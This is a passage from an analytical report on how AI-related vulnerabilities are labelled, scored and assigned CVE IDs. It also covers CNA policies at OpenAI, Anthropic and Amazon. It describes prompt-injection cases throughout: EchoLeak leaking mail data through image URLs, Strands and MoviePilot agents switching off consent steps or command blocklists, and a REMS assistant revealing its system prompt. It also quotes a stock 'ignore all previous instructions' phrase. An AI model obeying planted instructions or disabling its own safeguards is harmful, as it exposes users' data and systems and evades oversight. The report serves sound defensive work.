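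Researchers can also count AI-related CVEs by vendor. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* covers more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. This method includes flaws that don't involve a model and misses flaws in AI features from companies not on the list. Expel found evidence of exploitation for about 50 of the CVEs, or 4.2 percent. That figure is not comparable with VulnCheck's 1.4 percent for vulnerabilities in general, because Expel counted other signs of exploitation risk as well as actual attacks.

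The total for 2026 will almost certainly be higher. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 records by mid-November, and about 4,300 of them would be AI-related if AI's share had stayed at 4.42 percent. The true share could be lower because AI-assisted searches have added many records for ordinary software, or higher because there are many more AI agents to find vulnerabilities in.

Counting by weakness label avoids some of these judgements but introduces other errors. CWE-1427 labels software that builds prompts from outside data without separating that data from the developer's instructions. Two pages titled *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* list records with this label. GCVE's page, in a European vulnerability database, listed 19 in mid-October 2026. The page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 by early December.

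At least two of the 32 records have no evident connection to AI. One concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers, and the other concerns an installer from Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment. In both cases, an attacker can make the program load a malicious file from the wrong place. That weakness is labelled CWE-427, so the most likely explanation is that someone entered CWE-1427 by mistake.

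The label also misses cases that belong in the count. GCVE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) describes a vulnerability in Kiro IDE, a coding tool from Amazon. Crafted instructions could make Kiro's agent write to files that run automatically when the user opens a folder. Amazon filed the vulnerability under incorrect permissions.

| Count | What it includes | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maugeri | Records labelled AI Supply Chain or Adversarial AI | 2021 to 2025 | About 2,000 |
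| Girnus and colleagues | AI-related CVEs, including agents | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Expel | CVEs from 50 AI vendors | Up to publication | Over 1,250 |
| Fluency Security | AI frameworks and implementations, without secondary products | 2024 | 4 |
| CIRCL | Records with the CWE-1427 label | Up to early December 2026 | 32 |

### Mostly conventional bugs

Studies of particular kinds of AI software also find mainly familiar errors. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to large language models. Code injection was the most common weakness, appearing 24 times, while command injection and unsafe deserialization appeared 22 times each. A closer reading of 100 of the advisories found much the same pattern and no weakness specific to language models.

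Similar errors occur in software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) analyses 24 MCP-related CVEs. It cites records for two vulnerabilities in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, a version-control program. One let attackers inject arguments into Git commands (CVE-2025-68144), and the other let them bypass a check on which folder the server could use (CVE-2025-68145). Anthropic fixed both in the same release, but each has its own ID.

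*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that most vulnerabilities around language models are conventional, but it distinguishes those in which a model's output or decision affects another part of the program. It argues that CWE labels cannot fully capture the model's role in these cases. This weakens the conclusion that nothing new has emerged, because a study that sorts by CWE label misses any differences the labels don't express.

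Two records show that one description can cover both flaws that depend on a model and flaws that don't. CVE-2026-44717, in a small program called MCP Calculate Server, is titled "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution). The program passed mathematical expressions to a Python function that runs whatever code it receives, so anyone who could send it an expression could exploit the flaw, with or without a model. In Vibe-Trading (CVE-2026-114107), an attacker could plant instructions in a document or web page for the agent to turn into commands. The software ran those commands with full administrator rights and without asking for approval. This attack works only if the model follows the planted instructions.

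### When the model need not be fooled

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and running models. Because its model files can contain Python code, it has a setting called `weights_only` that should load the numbers and refuse anything else. CVE-2025-32434, from April 2025, covers a flaw that lets a crafted file run commands even with this setting on. The flaw affects versions up to 2.5.1 and was fixed in 2.6.0. A CNA had little reason to hesitate over assigning an identifier, since affected users were relying on the protection meant for untrusted files.

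The description does not include how a file gets past the setting, and the record lists no malicious files. A scanner can therefore find old copies of PyTorch, but a company would have to investigate separately to learn whether it loaded a malicious model before upgrading.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. When a user starts it in an unfamiliar folder, it shows a dialog asking whether they trust the contents. In versions before 1.0.111, a bug allowed code in the folder to run before the user had answered (CVE-2025-59536). An attacker could publish a malicious project and wait for somebody to open it in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed the bug, and copies with automatic updates enabled received the fix.

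The attack, as the record describes it, does not involve the model, so this is a bug in an AI product but hardly an AI vulnerability in the narrow sense. The description also omits which project files could trigger the code, so a developer who had opened a suspicious project a month earlier could not use it to work out what to look for.

Other coding agents put untrusted text into the model's instructions. The task manager Vikunja has a component called veans that passes project information to a coding agent. Before version 2.7.1, it copied project titles and task descriptions into the block of text that the agent treats as authoritative (CVE-2026-123498). A project member could write a task description that made the agent change a colleague's code or run commands. VulnCheck's record is unusually helpful because it includes who can write the text, where it enters and when the agent loads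 it.

The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, another coding agent, is less clear (CVE-2026-123653). It lists the faulty function and the patch but doesn't plainly describe the attack, so readers have to look for that in a linked report. The report was about version 1.17.8, but the record's list of affected versions starts at 2.0, so someone still using 1.17.8 would find no match. Because of the product's name, anyone counting records by keyword could also mistake this for a flaw in a DeepSeek model, when the faulty function is in the agent.

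### A consent step that the model could switch off

Strands Agents Tools is Amazon's library of tools for AI agents. Its `python_repl` tool runs Python code on the agent's computer and normally asks a person for consent first. Its `batch` tool lets the agent call several tools at once and passes on the settings for each. In August 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-78379, a vulnerability in how the two tools work together. A crafted prompt could make the agent call `python_repl` through `batch` with `non_interactive_mode` among its settings, which skipped the consent step and ran the attacker's code.

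Amazon tells users to upgrade to version 0.8.5. Its record does not describe what changed in the code, which models Amazon tested or how often the attack worked. It also does not specify whether the crafted prompt must come from the agent's user or can arrive in a web page that the agent reads. This matters a lot in practice, because a company that may trust its own staff still can't vouch for every web page.

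The underlying flaw was that the model could control a setting meant to restrain it. MoviePilot, a media program with an AI agent, had a similar flaw (CVE-2026-77931). Malicious text in a web page or a torrent's metadata could lead the model to set `confirm_dangerous` to true, which bypassed the program's list of forbidden commands.

In October, Amazon published CVE-2026-115415, which concerns another tool in the Strands library. The tool reads the settings of the computer the agent runs on. These can include passwords and access keys, which the tool normally hides, but a crafted prompt could turn the hiding off. Version 0.8.5 was still vulnerable, and version 0.8.6 fixed the flaw. Amazon also told users to replace any credentials the tool might have exposed, because upgrading does not stop an attacker from using a key they have already copied.

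### Prompt injection that leaks data

GitLab, a software development platform, has published two prompt-injection records with quite different levels of detail. CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025 under a 2024 ID, covers an attack that could extract the contents of a private issue (a confidential bug report or discussion). The vulnerability dated back to version 16.0, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The description mentions prompt injection, but not which AI feature was vulnerable, where the attacker placed the instructions or how the text left GitLab.

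In a later record, CVE-2026-96893, GitLab attributes the fault to how its software assembled the context of an AI conversation. A logged-in user could insert content into an agent's instructions, and commands could then run in other users' names. GitLab says only that this was possible "under certain conditions".

The best-known leak is CVE-2025-32711, or EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email as background material, follow the instructions and place private information in the web address of an image. The victim's browser then automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the victim having to click on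 anything.

Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The CVE record's description is a single sentence about AI command injection that discloses information over a network. An administrator could not tell from it that receiving an email was enough to be exposed, or that an image request carried the data out. The record also has no information on whether Microsoft improved its detection of malicious instructions, blocked the images or limited what Copilot retrieves.

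Records can give more detail than this without publishing a ready-made attack. In Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools, an AI agent treated file and folder names as part of its instructions (CVE-2026-44688). Template files in a project could also replace the agent's instructions altogether (CVE-2026-46580). Both records explain that an attacker could combine the flaw with other features to leak data through images or run commands. The Eclipse Foundation fixed both flaws in version 1.71.0 but gave them separate IDs, which lets developers test each one on its own.

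### A system prompt with its own CVE ID

OpsTree's REMS, a product for monitoring computer systems, includes a chat assistant that helps find the causes of faults. According to CVE-2026-126767, a logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. The stated harm is that the prompt's internal instructions would help an attacker write further prompt injections.

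Of these records, this one has the weakest case for an ID. A system prompt that tells an assistant to be polite is not very sensitive, and a developer should not rely on users never seeing it. Disclosure matters much more if the prompt contains a password or describes how to reach internal tools. The record describes the REMS prompt only as "internal orchestration instructions", so readers cannot tell how sensitive it was. Another CNA could reasonably have classed the attack as a way around an imperfect safeguard.

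The record also includes no statement from the supplier, OpsTree. VulnCheck assigned the ID, and the record's references are a researcher's write-up, a product page and VulnCheck's own advisory. VulnCheck published the record on 11 November 2026, within ten minutes of reserving the number and about seven weeks after the flaw became public. The record lists all versions through 1.0.0 as affected, but names no fixed version and gives customers no instructions for solving the problem.

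### Kiro Web and its list of models

Kiro Web is an Amazon coding agent that runs on the company's servers, where each subscriber has a development environment. On 25 November 2026, Amazon published CVE-2026-136267, which lists particular AI models as a condition of the vulnerability. An attacker crafts content that the agent processes and repeats to the user. Because Kiro Web did not properly separate data from markup (the tags that tell software how to treat text), the repeated content could execute commands in the subscriber's environment.

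The attack worked with certain models. Amazon gives five examples: Qwen3-coder-next, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. It does not explain why these models in particular. One plausible reason is that they output action requests as tagged text, so Kiro's software could treat a copied passage with the same tags as a real request. Another is that other models changed or omitted the dangerous passage when they repeated it. If so, users of those other models were protected only by behavior that an update might change.

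The only affected product in the record is Kiro Web, which fits NVIDIA's position that vulnerabilities belong to the software around a model. But the choice of model evidently affected who was exposed, and a subscriber who had known this in September could have switched to another one. The list of models would have been useful then, even though none of them received an ID. It is less useful after the fix, and because the five models are only examples, subscribers who used other models cannot tell whether they were safe.

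Amazon gives dates in place of version numbers, as the rules allow for a hosted service. The vulnerable period began on 18 May and ended around 30 October. The exact end is unclear because the description covers Kiro Web "before" 30 October, while the machine-readable data includes that day. The record lacks the tag that CNAs must use for vulnerabilities that exist only in hosted services, so a search by that tag would not find it.

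Amazon states that it "has addressed this issue" and that customers need to do nothing. That is true of the repair, which only Amazon could make, but subscribers cannot tell from the statement whether anyone used the vulnerability against them between May and October. CISA's note on the record lists no known exploitation, but it relies on public information, and Amazon may hold the logs that could show whether a particular subscriber was attacked. A subscriber who kept access keys in the environment might sensibly replace them anyway, as Amazon recommended in the Strands case.

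### Does a fix outside the model remove the vulnerability?

Whether Kiro Web is still vulnerable depends on how Amazon fixed it, which the record does not describe. If Amazon changed the software so that text repeated by a model can never become a command, the vulnerability is gone whichever model the subscriber chooses. The models may still repeat malicious passages, but these would appear as harmless text. If Amazon only filtered out certain tags, an attacker might find others that work. If it only withdrew the five models, a new model that also repeats malicious passages could bring the problem back.

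A good test of such a repair is whether it still works when the model does exactly what the attacker wants. Amazon attributes CVE-2026-10591, a flaw in Kiro IDE, to insufficient limits on where the agent could write. A strict limit works even if the agent obeys every malicious instruction, because the software refuses to change the protected files. The Strands consent step is secure against a misled model only if nothing the model writes can turn it off. Training a model to ignore suspicious text does not pass this test, although it may make attacks much rarer.

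Passing the test for one action does not make the whole product safe, since an agent that cannot write to a protected file may still be able to send a private file to a stranger. Gridinsoft's *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution* describes another attack on Kiro, in which the agent read hidden instructions on a web page. That flaw has no CVE ID, and Gridinsoft writes only that updating "closes the reported path". It also says the attack did not succeed every time, because the model's behaviour varied.

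Under CVE's definitions, a repair outside the model can completely remove the vulnerability that a record describes, even though the weakness that made the attack possible remains in the model. A different way to exploit that weakness can then be a new vulnerability with its own ID. When a product has several records of this kind, the number of IDs does not show whether the supplier repairs each attack path properly or keeps patching symptoms.

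The CWE entry that CIRCL reproduces recommends running each test several times, and again whenever a developer changes the model or updates its weights. Customers using software like Strands can run these tests after an upgrade and keep the version they tested. A Kiro Web subscriber cannot stay on a particular version, and the CVE Record does not describe the repair for them to test against.

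## How AI flaws are classified, scored and matched to products

Most companies use software to sort CVE Records by type of weakness, severity and affected product, so an error in any of those fields can hide a record from the people who need it. CNAs fill in the same fields for AI products as for other products, and the quality of the entries varies.

### Four CWE entries for AI

CWE had little on AI until 2024, when a working group of experts from industry and government began reviewing submissions about it. The group's first results came out with CWE 4.15 in July 2024, according to Cisco, whose staff help lead the group. Four entries now deal directly with AI.

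| Entry | The weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts in a way that lets the model confuse outside text with the developer's instructions | A task description that a coding agent takes as an order |
| CWE-1426 | A product does not properly check a model's output against its security, content or privacy policy | A program that runs whatever code a model writes |
| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that make wrong or unexpected output too common | A medical summariser with its randomness set too high |
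| CWE-1039 | A recognition system copes badly with inputs that an attacker has subtly altered | A doctored stop sign |

CWE-1427 is the entry CNAs are most likely to need for prompt injection. CWE files it under command injection (CWE-77), and an example in version 4.20, which CIRCL reproduces, shows why. A small program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and inserts whatever the user types as their numbers. An attacker types a valid number followed by a request to ignore all previous instructions and write a poem about parrots in the style of a pirate, and the chatbot writes the poem. The suggested fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits.

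That repair works because a valid number has a fixed form. An email assistant can't be repaired the same way, because a legitimate email can contain almost any sentence. CWE-1427 nonetheless rates cleaning user input as highly effective and recommends removing "misleading or dangerous characters". This advice suits database commands, where an attacker often needs a quotation mark or a semicolon, but a malicious instruction in plain English needs no unusual characters.

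In another, more realistic example from the entry, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt and reveals it when asked. CWE's first fix is an instruction never to repeat the token, but according to CWE, only thorough testing and continuous monitoring could confirm that this works. Only the second fix, keeping secrets out of the prompt, protects the token even if the model does exactly what the attacker wants.

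The entry also has a confusing note for people who assign labels. The entry's description covers prompts built from any external data, and mentions Wikipedia as a possible source. But according to the note, a different label might be needed for jailbreaks, or for prompts that draw on third-party sources the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model reads later. Most of the serious attacks on agents work this way.

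VulnCheck has used CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. Its records for Vibe-Trading and another agent, LangAlpha (CVE-2026-109440), have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles. Both describe the flaw as the software running the model's commands without an approval step or a list of permitted commands. That flaw is closer to CWE-1426, because the supplier can fix it by checking the model's output, whatever the prompt contained.

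CWE-1426 is broader than CVE in that its definition includes a product's content policy. A chatbot that fails to check its output and shows users racist abuse therefore has a recognised weakness. This flaw would not normally get a CVE ID, because no attacker gains access to anything.

### What CWE 5.0 changed

CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses, bringing the total to 956, according to CWE's *News & Events* (2026). It changed little in the AI entries. CWE's comparison of versions 4.20 and 5.0 lists new examples as the only substantive change to CWE-1427. The description of CWE-1039 changed, as it had in an earlier overhaul, and CWE-1426 gained notes on maintenance and research gaps.

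The new weaknesses don't appear to include any that CWE regards as specific to AI. In April 2026, version 4.20 had added an AI view of the catalogue, with one group for weaknesses specific to AI and another for general software weaknesses that occur in AI products. The comparison shows membership changes only in the general group.

The more useful change is in how CWE describes a product's life cycle. Earlier versions had phases such as design and implementation, which suit programs better than models. Entries can now name AI phases as well, and CIRCL's current copy of CWE-1427 lists training as a phase when the weakness can arise. This bears on NVIDIA's argument that vulnerabilities belong to the software around a model. Under CWE, a developer can introduce a weakness during training, but CWE doesn't determine whether the resulting model should get a CVE ID.

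Security tools may take a while to use the new information because the new data format is partly incompatible with the old one. CWE published version 4.21 on the same day for tools that have not switched, but that version includes some of the new information only as notes, which programs cannot easily search.

### Few labels, and some wrong ones

CWE-1427 had 32 records in early December 2026, far fewer than the roughly 670 attacks on models that Maugeri counted. This is partly because CWE-1427 only appeared in November 2024 and CNAs rarely relabel old records.

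CNAs can also leave the label out for good reasons. One of the entry's examples is CVE-2024-5565, which affects a library that uses a model to write database queries. An attacker's prompt changed the code that the library ran to display the results, so the attacker could run any Python code. CWE describes this as a chain from prompt injection to code injection (CWE-94). A CNA that listed only code injection would be correct, but a search for CWE-1427 would miss the record. Amazon avoided this problem for Kiro Web by listing both CWE-1427 and operating system command injection (CWE-78).

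The records for IBM's library-call flaw (CVE-2026-124158) and the Johnson Controls installer are mislabelled and should not be in CIRCL's list. The Johnson Controls description repeats the error by attributing the flaw to "input used for LLM prompting", so a building manager could reasonably conclude that the installer contains a chatbot. These are two of the ten most recent entries in the list, so anyone using the label to measure prompt injection would need to read every record.

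A milder problem affects CVE-2026-102344, a flaw in an editor called Lavish. Its local server did not check who was sending requests, so a malicious website could read files on the user's computer. If the site knew or guessed the path of a file the user was working on, it could also queue instructions for the AI agent. GitHub, the CNA, gave the record four labels, including missing authentication and CWE-1427. CWE-1427 is defensible because the attacker can write prompts, but authentication would stop the attack without any change to how Lavish builds its prompts.

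### Two scores for one flaw

Amazon scored CVE-2026-136267, the Kiro Web flaw, 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. Each score comes from a vector, a line of abbreviated answers to fixed questions about the attack. The table lists Amazon's answers with their abbreviations. For example, `AT:P` in the version 4.0 vector means that attack requirements are present.

| Metric | Question | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
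|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where can the attacker strike? | Network (N) | Network (N) |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Is the attack difficult to carry out? | Low (L) | Low (L) |
| Attack requirements (AT) | Does the attack depend on conditions in the target that the attacker does not control? | Not a separate metric | Present (P) |
| Privileges required (PR) | Does the attacker need an account? | None (N) | None (N) |
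| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody else take part? | Required (R) | Active (A) |
| Scope (S) | Does the damage cross into components under separate control? | Unchanged (U) | Replaced by SC, SI and SA |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (C, I, A; later VC, VI, VA) | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability does it lose? | High (H) for all | High (H) for all |
| Impact on other systems (SC, SI, SA) | How much do they lose? | Not a separate metric | None (N) for all |

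Version 3.1 converts the answers to numbers and adds two subscores, one for impact and one for ease of attack. High impact on all three properties gives 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. Ease of attack gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The total is 8.71, and CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 8.8. The 0.62 applies because the attack needs a user's involvement. If it didn't, that number would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8.

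Version 4.0 has no equation of this kind. FIRST, the association of incident response teams that maintains CVSS, sorted the possible vectors into groups and used experts' judgements to rank them. A vector's score depends on its group, with a small adjustment for its position within the group. Amazon answered "present" for attack requirements, which moved Kiro Web into a lower group. The score would have been 8.6 with "none", so this answer accounts for 1.1 of the 1.3 points between the two scores.

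Amazon does not explain its answer, but the likely reason is that the attack worked only with certain models. If so, only one letter of the score reflects the choice of model, and that letter would also be used for a flaw that depends on an unusual network setting.

The user interaction metric also depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. In version 4.0, "active" means that the user must do something deliberate that makes the attack possible, while "passive" covers ordinary use of the product. Amazon chose "active" for Kiro Web and VulnCheck chose "passive" for Vibe-Trading, though in both cases a user's agent processes content that an attacker has prepared. Either answer is defensible, because the metric is designed around a person who opens a file or visits a page, and an agent may read the content hours later with nobody watching.

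CIRCL's list shows how much such choices matter.

| Product | What the attacker can do | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe-Trading | Run commands with full administrator rights | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| LangAlpha | Run code in a sandbox and steal stored secrets | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Kiro Web | Run commands in a subscriber's development environment | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Strands environment tool | Read passwords and access keys | 6.5 | 5.9 |
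| REMS | Read the system prompt | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Vikunja | Make a colleague's agent change code or run commands | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The scores in the last two rows are hard to accept as a guide to what to fix first. VulnCheck, which scored both, treated the REMS attack as easy and the Vikunja attack as complex, dependent on special conditions and limited in effect. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as a coding agent that asks for permission before it acts, but the Vikunja record does not give any. A company that fixes only flaws scored above 4.0 would fix the leaked system prompt but leave its developers' agents open to attack by a hostile colleague.

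### What CVSS has no field for

CVSS cannot record how often an attack works. Version 4.0's attack requirements metric covers attacks that may need several attempts, but it gives the same value to an attack that succeeds 2 percent of the time and one that succeeds 60 percent. A useful success rate would have to include the number of attempts and successes, and the exact model and settings tested. It would also go out of date whenever the provider changed the model.

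Harmful content is a bigger omission. An attack that doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability scores zero in both versions of CVSS. A jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for making a nerve agent would score lower than the leak of a harmless system prompt. Version 4.0 has an optional safety field for injuries to people, which suits a flaw in an insulin pump, but the field doesn't change the base score. Amazon left this field undefined for Kiro Web.

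CVSS can express part of what makes agents dangerous through its three metrics for impact on other systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, urges scorers to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools or through other agents. Counting these systems can raise the score. The Kiro Web flaw, for example, would score 9.4 instead of 8.6 if it had no attack requirements and a high impact on other systems.

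CNAs rarely seem to follow this advice. Amazon, scoring Kiro Web, and VulnCheck, scoring LangAlpha, both recorded no impact on other systems. For LangAlpha this is doubtful, because the secrets an attacker could steal presumably give access to other systems. CVSS also has no metric for whether an agent acts without approval or still has a planted instruction in memory the next day.

### OWASP's scoring system for agents

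OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill this gap. The current draft appears to be version 0.8, which Spektion, a security company, also gives as the version in mid-2026. It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors are autonomy, tools, natural language control, use of context, non-determinism, opacity, memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. An assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if none is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection. Unless the assessor has evidence to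 the contrary, the threat multiplier defaults to 0.97 and the mitigation factor to 1.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8, or Medium. The agent scores 1 on six factors, 0.5 on three and 0 on changeable identity, for a total of 7.5. The uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or 3.06, which brings the final score to 8.9, just below Critical.

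Even OWASP's own example contains a questionable rating. The agent gets full marks for self-modification because it retrieves information from the poisoned database, but OWASP's scoring guide reserves full marks for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. A 0 for this factor would make the score 8.4. That wouldn't change the band here, but two assessors could easily disagree when they have ten such judgements to make.

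A more serious objection is that AIVSS pushes nearly every score toward the top of the scale. In nine of OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores between 5.3 and 9.4 become AIVSS scores between 8.3 and 10.0, and the number rated Critical rises from three to seven. A factor sum of only 6 would raise Kiro Web's score from 7.5 to 9.0, which is Critical. A company with many agents would find most of its flaws scored near the top, which would give it little help in deciding which to fix first.

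For minor flaws, AIVSS mostly measures the agent. OWASP mentions a flaw whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, and advises companies in such cases to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on the patch. That is sensible when an agent is over-powerful, but the formula would rate even a harmless bug in the public relations agent as High, because that agent still gets 7.3 with the CVSS score set to zero. The factors also count some things twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the agent's ability to run code raises the CVSS score and also gets the maximum score for tools.

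AIVSS does not solve the problem of attacks that work only sometimes, either. OWASP argues that assessors should think in terms of probability, but the formula does not include an attack's success rate. It adds points for unpredictable behaviour, so an attack on an erratic agent scores higher than the same attack on an agent that always obeys.

OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, but the mitigation factor can push the final score below it. In OWASP's tool misuse example, strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, reducing it from 9.9 to 6.6, although the CVSS score is 9.4. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it with data from real deployments. It also warns that the scores only rank flaws, so nobody should average them or read much into a difference between 9.4 and 9.7.

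Scores from different drafts are not comparable. Lakera's *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* describes a version that averaged the CVSS and agent scores, then adjusted for the threat. The public relations example would score about 6.7 before that adjustment. Another draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, multiplied nine AI ratings, each apparently between 0 and 1, so nine ratings of 0.5 would produce about 0.002.

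The ten factors are probably more useful as a checklist than as a score. OWASP is also working on a version of SSVC, a method that replaces scores with a short series of questions that lead to a decision. CISA already adds answers to three SSVC questions to many CVE Records. For Kiro Web, the answers are no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact. A question about whether the agent can act without approval would fit well in such a series, and would be easier to answer consistently than the ten factors are to score.

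### Why models are hard to name

A company can make little use of a severity score unless it knows whether it has the affected product. Most scanners match software by its CPE name. In version 5.2.0 of its record format, the CVE Program added a second option, the package URL, which identifies a package by where developers download it.

The CPE name for Vikunja, a task manager, covers the whole product, but its package URL points to veans, the component with the flaw. A scanner that uses the CPE name would warn every company with an old copy of Vikunja, while one that uses the package URL would warn only those that had installed veans.

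Package URLs can also identify models on Hugging Face, the largest public model collection, down to a particular revision. This works as long as people use the model unchanged, but they often modify it. Suppose a hospital downloads an open model, compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, trains it further on its own letters and saves it as "letters-v3". A year later, a CNA publishes a record for a backdoor in the original. The hospital's model has a different name, and every weight file has a different fingerprint, so a scanner finds no match even though the backdoor may well have survived.

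To catch such cases, the hospital would need an inventory that records where each model came from. Two common software inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and their origins. But somebody has to fill them in at every step, and if a single developer copies a model without noting its source, later users can't use the inventory to trace its origins. Even a complete inventory would show only that "letters-v3" descends from a backdoored model, so the hospital would still have to test whether the trigger works.

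Flaws are hard to match to hosted models because a model can change while its name stays the same. Some providers offer dated versions that customers can request by name. These help, but the provider can still change the filters and hidden instructions around the model. A customer who wants to know whether a flaw affected them on a past date needs logs of which version answered each request.

The Kiro Web record has both difficulties. Amazon listed the five models only in the description, which scanners can't reliably use. The record format lets a CNA specify that a product is vulnerable only in combination with another, such as a particular operating system. Amazon could have tried this for Kiro Web, but it would have needed an agreed name for each model, and it gave the five only as examples.

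### The NVD's narrower role

For years, companies could count on NIST to fill gaps in CVE Records. Since April 2026, it has concentrated on its priority groups, such as software in federal use. PyTorch and other widely used frameworks have a fair chance of qualifying, because government researchers use them. A small agent package that a few thousand developers downloaded last month probably does not. An agent with administrator rights does not necessarily qualify as critical software, another priority group. That category includes programs designed to run with elevated privileges, but many agents have them only because a developer was careless.

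Missing product identifiers are a bigger problem than missing severity scores. The ten most recent records in CIRCL's list all have a score from the CNA, but only five have a CPE name. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha have package URLs instead. REMS, Lavish and the Johnson Controls installer have neither, so a scanner would have to match them by supplier and product name, which is less reliable. If NIST doesn't add CPE names to these records, a company could run one of the products, scan its machines every night and never receive a warning.

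The NVD modernisation that NIST put out for public consultation in August could close some of the gaps in AI records automatically. A program could often work out a missing package name from the project's source code link, and a language model could detect that a label about prompts does not belong on an IBM library call. Naming AI models is harder to automate, because no authority decides when a modified copy becomes a different product.

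## Who assigns the identifiers

Amazon gave the Kiro Web flaw a CVE ID even though customers had nothing to install. OpenAI would probably not have assigned one to the same flaw in a service it runs. Both companies are CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) under the same rules, but the rules leave so much to a CNA's judgement that a company's own policy often determines whether a flaw gets a public record.

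### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's CVE assignment policy, published on 20 November 2025, covers vulnerabilities "discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes" (OpenAI, 2025). This leaves out anything its own staff find in the normal course of their work. OpenAI may still assign IDs to those flaws, but it doesn't promise to. The CVE rules don't distinguish between vulnerabilities by how they were found. If an OpenAI engineer discovers that Codex, the company's coding agent, lets a project file run commands on a user's computer, users need to update just as they would if an outsider had found the flaw.

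OpenAI excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report them through other channels. Excluding jailbreaks and hallucinations mostly agrees with the CVE rules. Prompt injection is less clear, because OpenAI does not mention it. A finder who shows that an injected instruction leaked a user's files has a good case, since the policy covers anything that could reasonably compromise confidentiality. OpenAI's staff could also use the phrase "policy bypasses" to reject a report of a bypass that has a real security impact.

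OpenAI says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". This clause has the widest effect, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming interface both run on the company's servers and make up most of what its customers use. The clause leaves OpenAI reserving IDs mainly for flaws in software it distributes, such as its apps and code libraries. Sorting flaws by where the software runs comes close to deciding by type of technology alone, which the CVE Program forbids. OpenAI could reply that it allows exceptions, and that its real reason is that customers don't need to do anything about server-side flaws.

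OpenAI could also lose some control because of this clause. If a vulnerability is already public and the CNA has documented in advance that it will not assign an ID, the question goes to a Root without the usual wait of up to 72 hours. A researcher who had published a flaw in ChatGPT could therefore cite OpenAI's policy as the refusal, though the Root would first have to decide whether "generally not" counts as a refusal.

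OpenAI also restricts IDs to flaws that are exploitable and "important", a word it does not define. It assigns none for informational findings, misconfigurations or defence-in-depth fixes, which strengthen backup protections in case the main one fails. Excluding misconfigurations is reasonable if OpenAI means customers' mistakes. If it also means unsafe settings that OpenAI ships, the exclusion conflicts with CVE's recommendation to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities.

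The rest of the policy is more favourable to finders. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, often reserves an ID as soon as it has confirmed the flaw, and tells the finder the number. It lists its public IDs on one page, with links to advisories. But it asks finders to keep the flaw confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, and gives no deadline for either.

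### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

According to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope that covers the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. The article appears to be machine-written, so the date and scope are uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in August that the CVE Program had recently given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status, but it described the scope as vulnerabilities that their models find in certain software. Only Callahan's account therefore indicates that Anthropic can also assign identifiers to flaws in its own products.

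If that account is right, a flaw in Anthropic's hosted Claude service could get an ID, since "services" are in scope. Other CNAs have similar scopes. For example, the data protection company Commvault covers its "SaaS and software products" (SaaS, or software as a service, is hosted software), according to a CVE newsletter that patchcontrol (2025) reposted. Such a scope allows a company to assign IDs to flaws in its hosted services but does not commit it to doing so.

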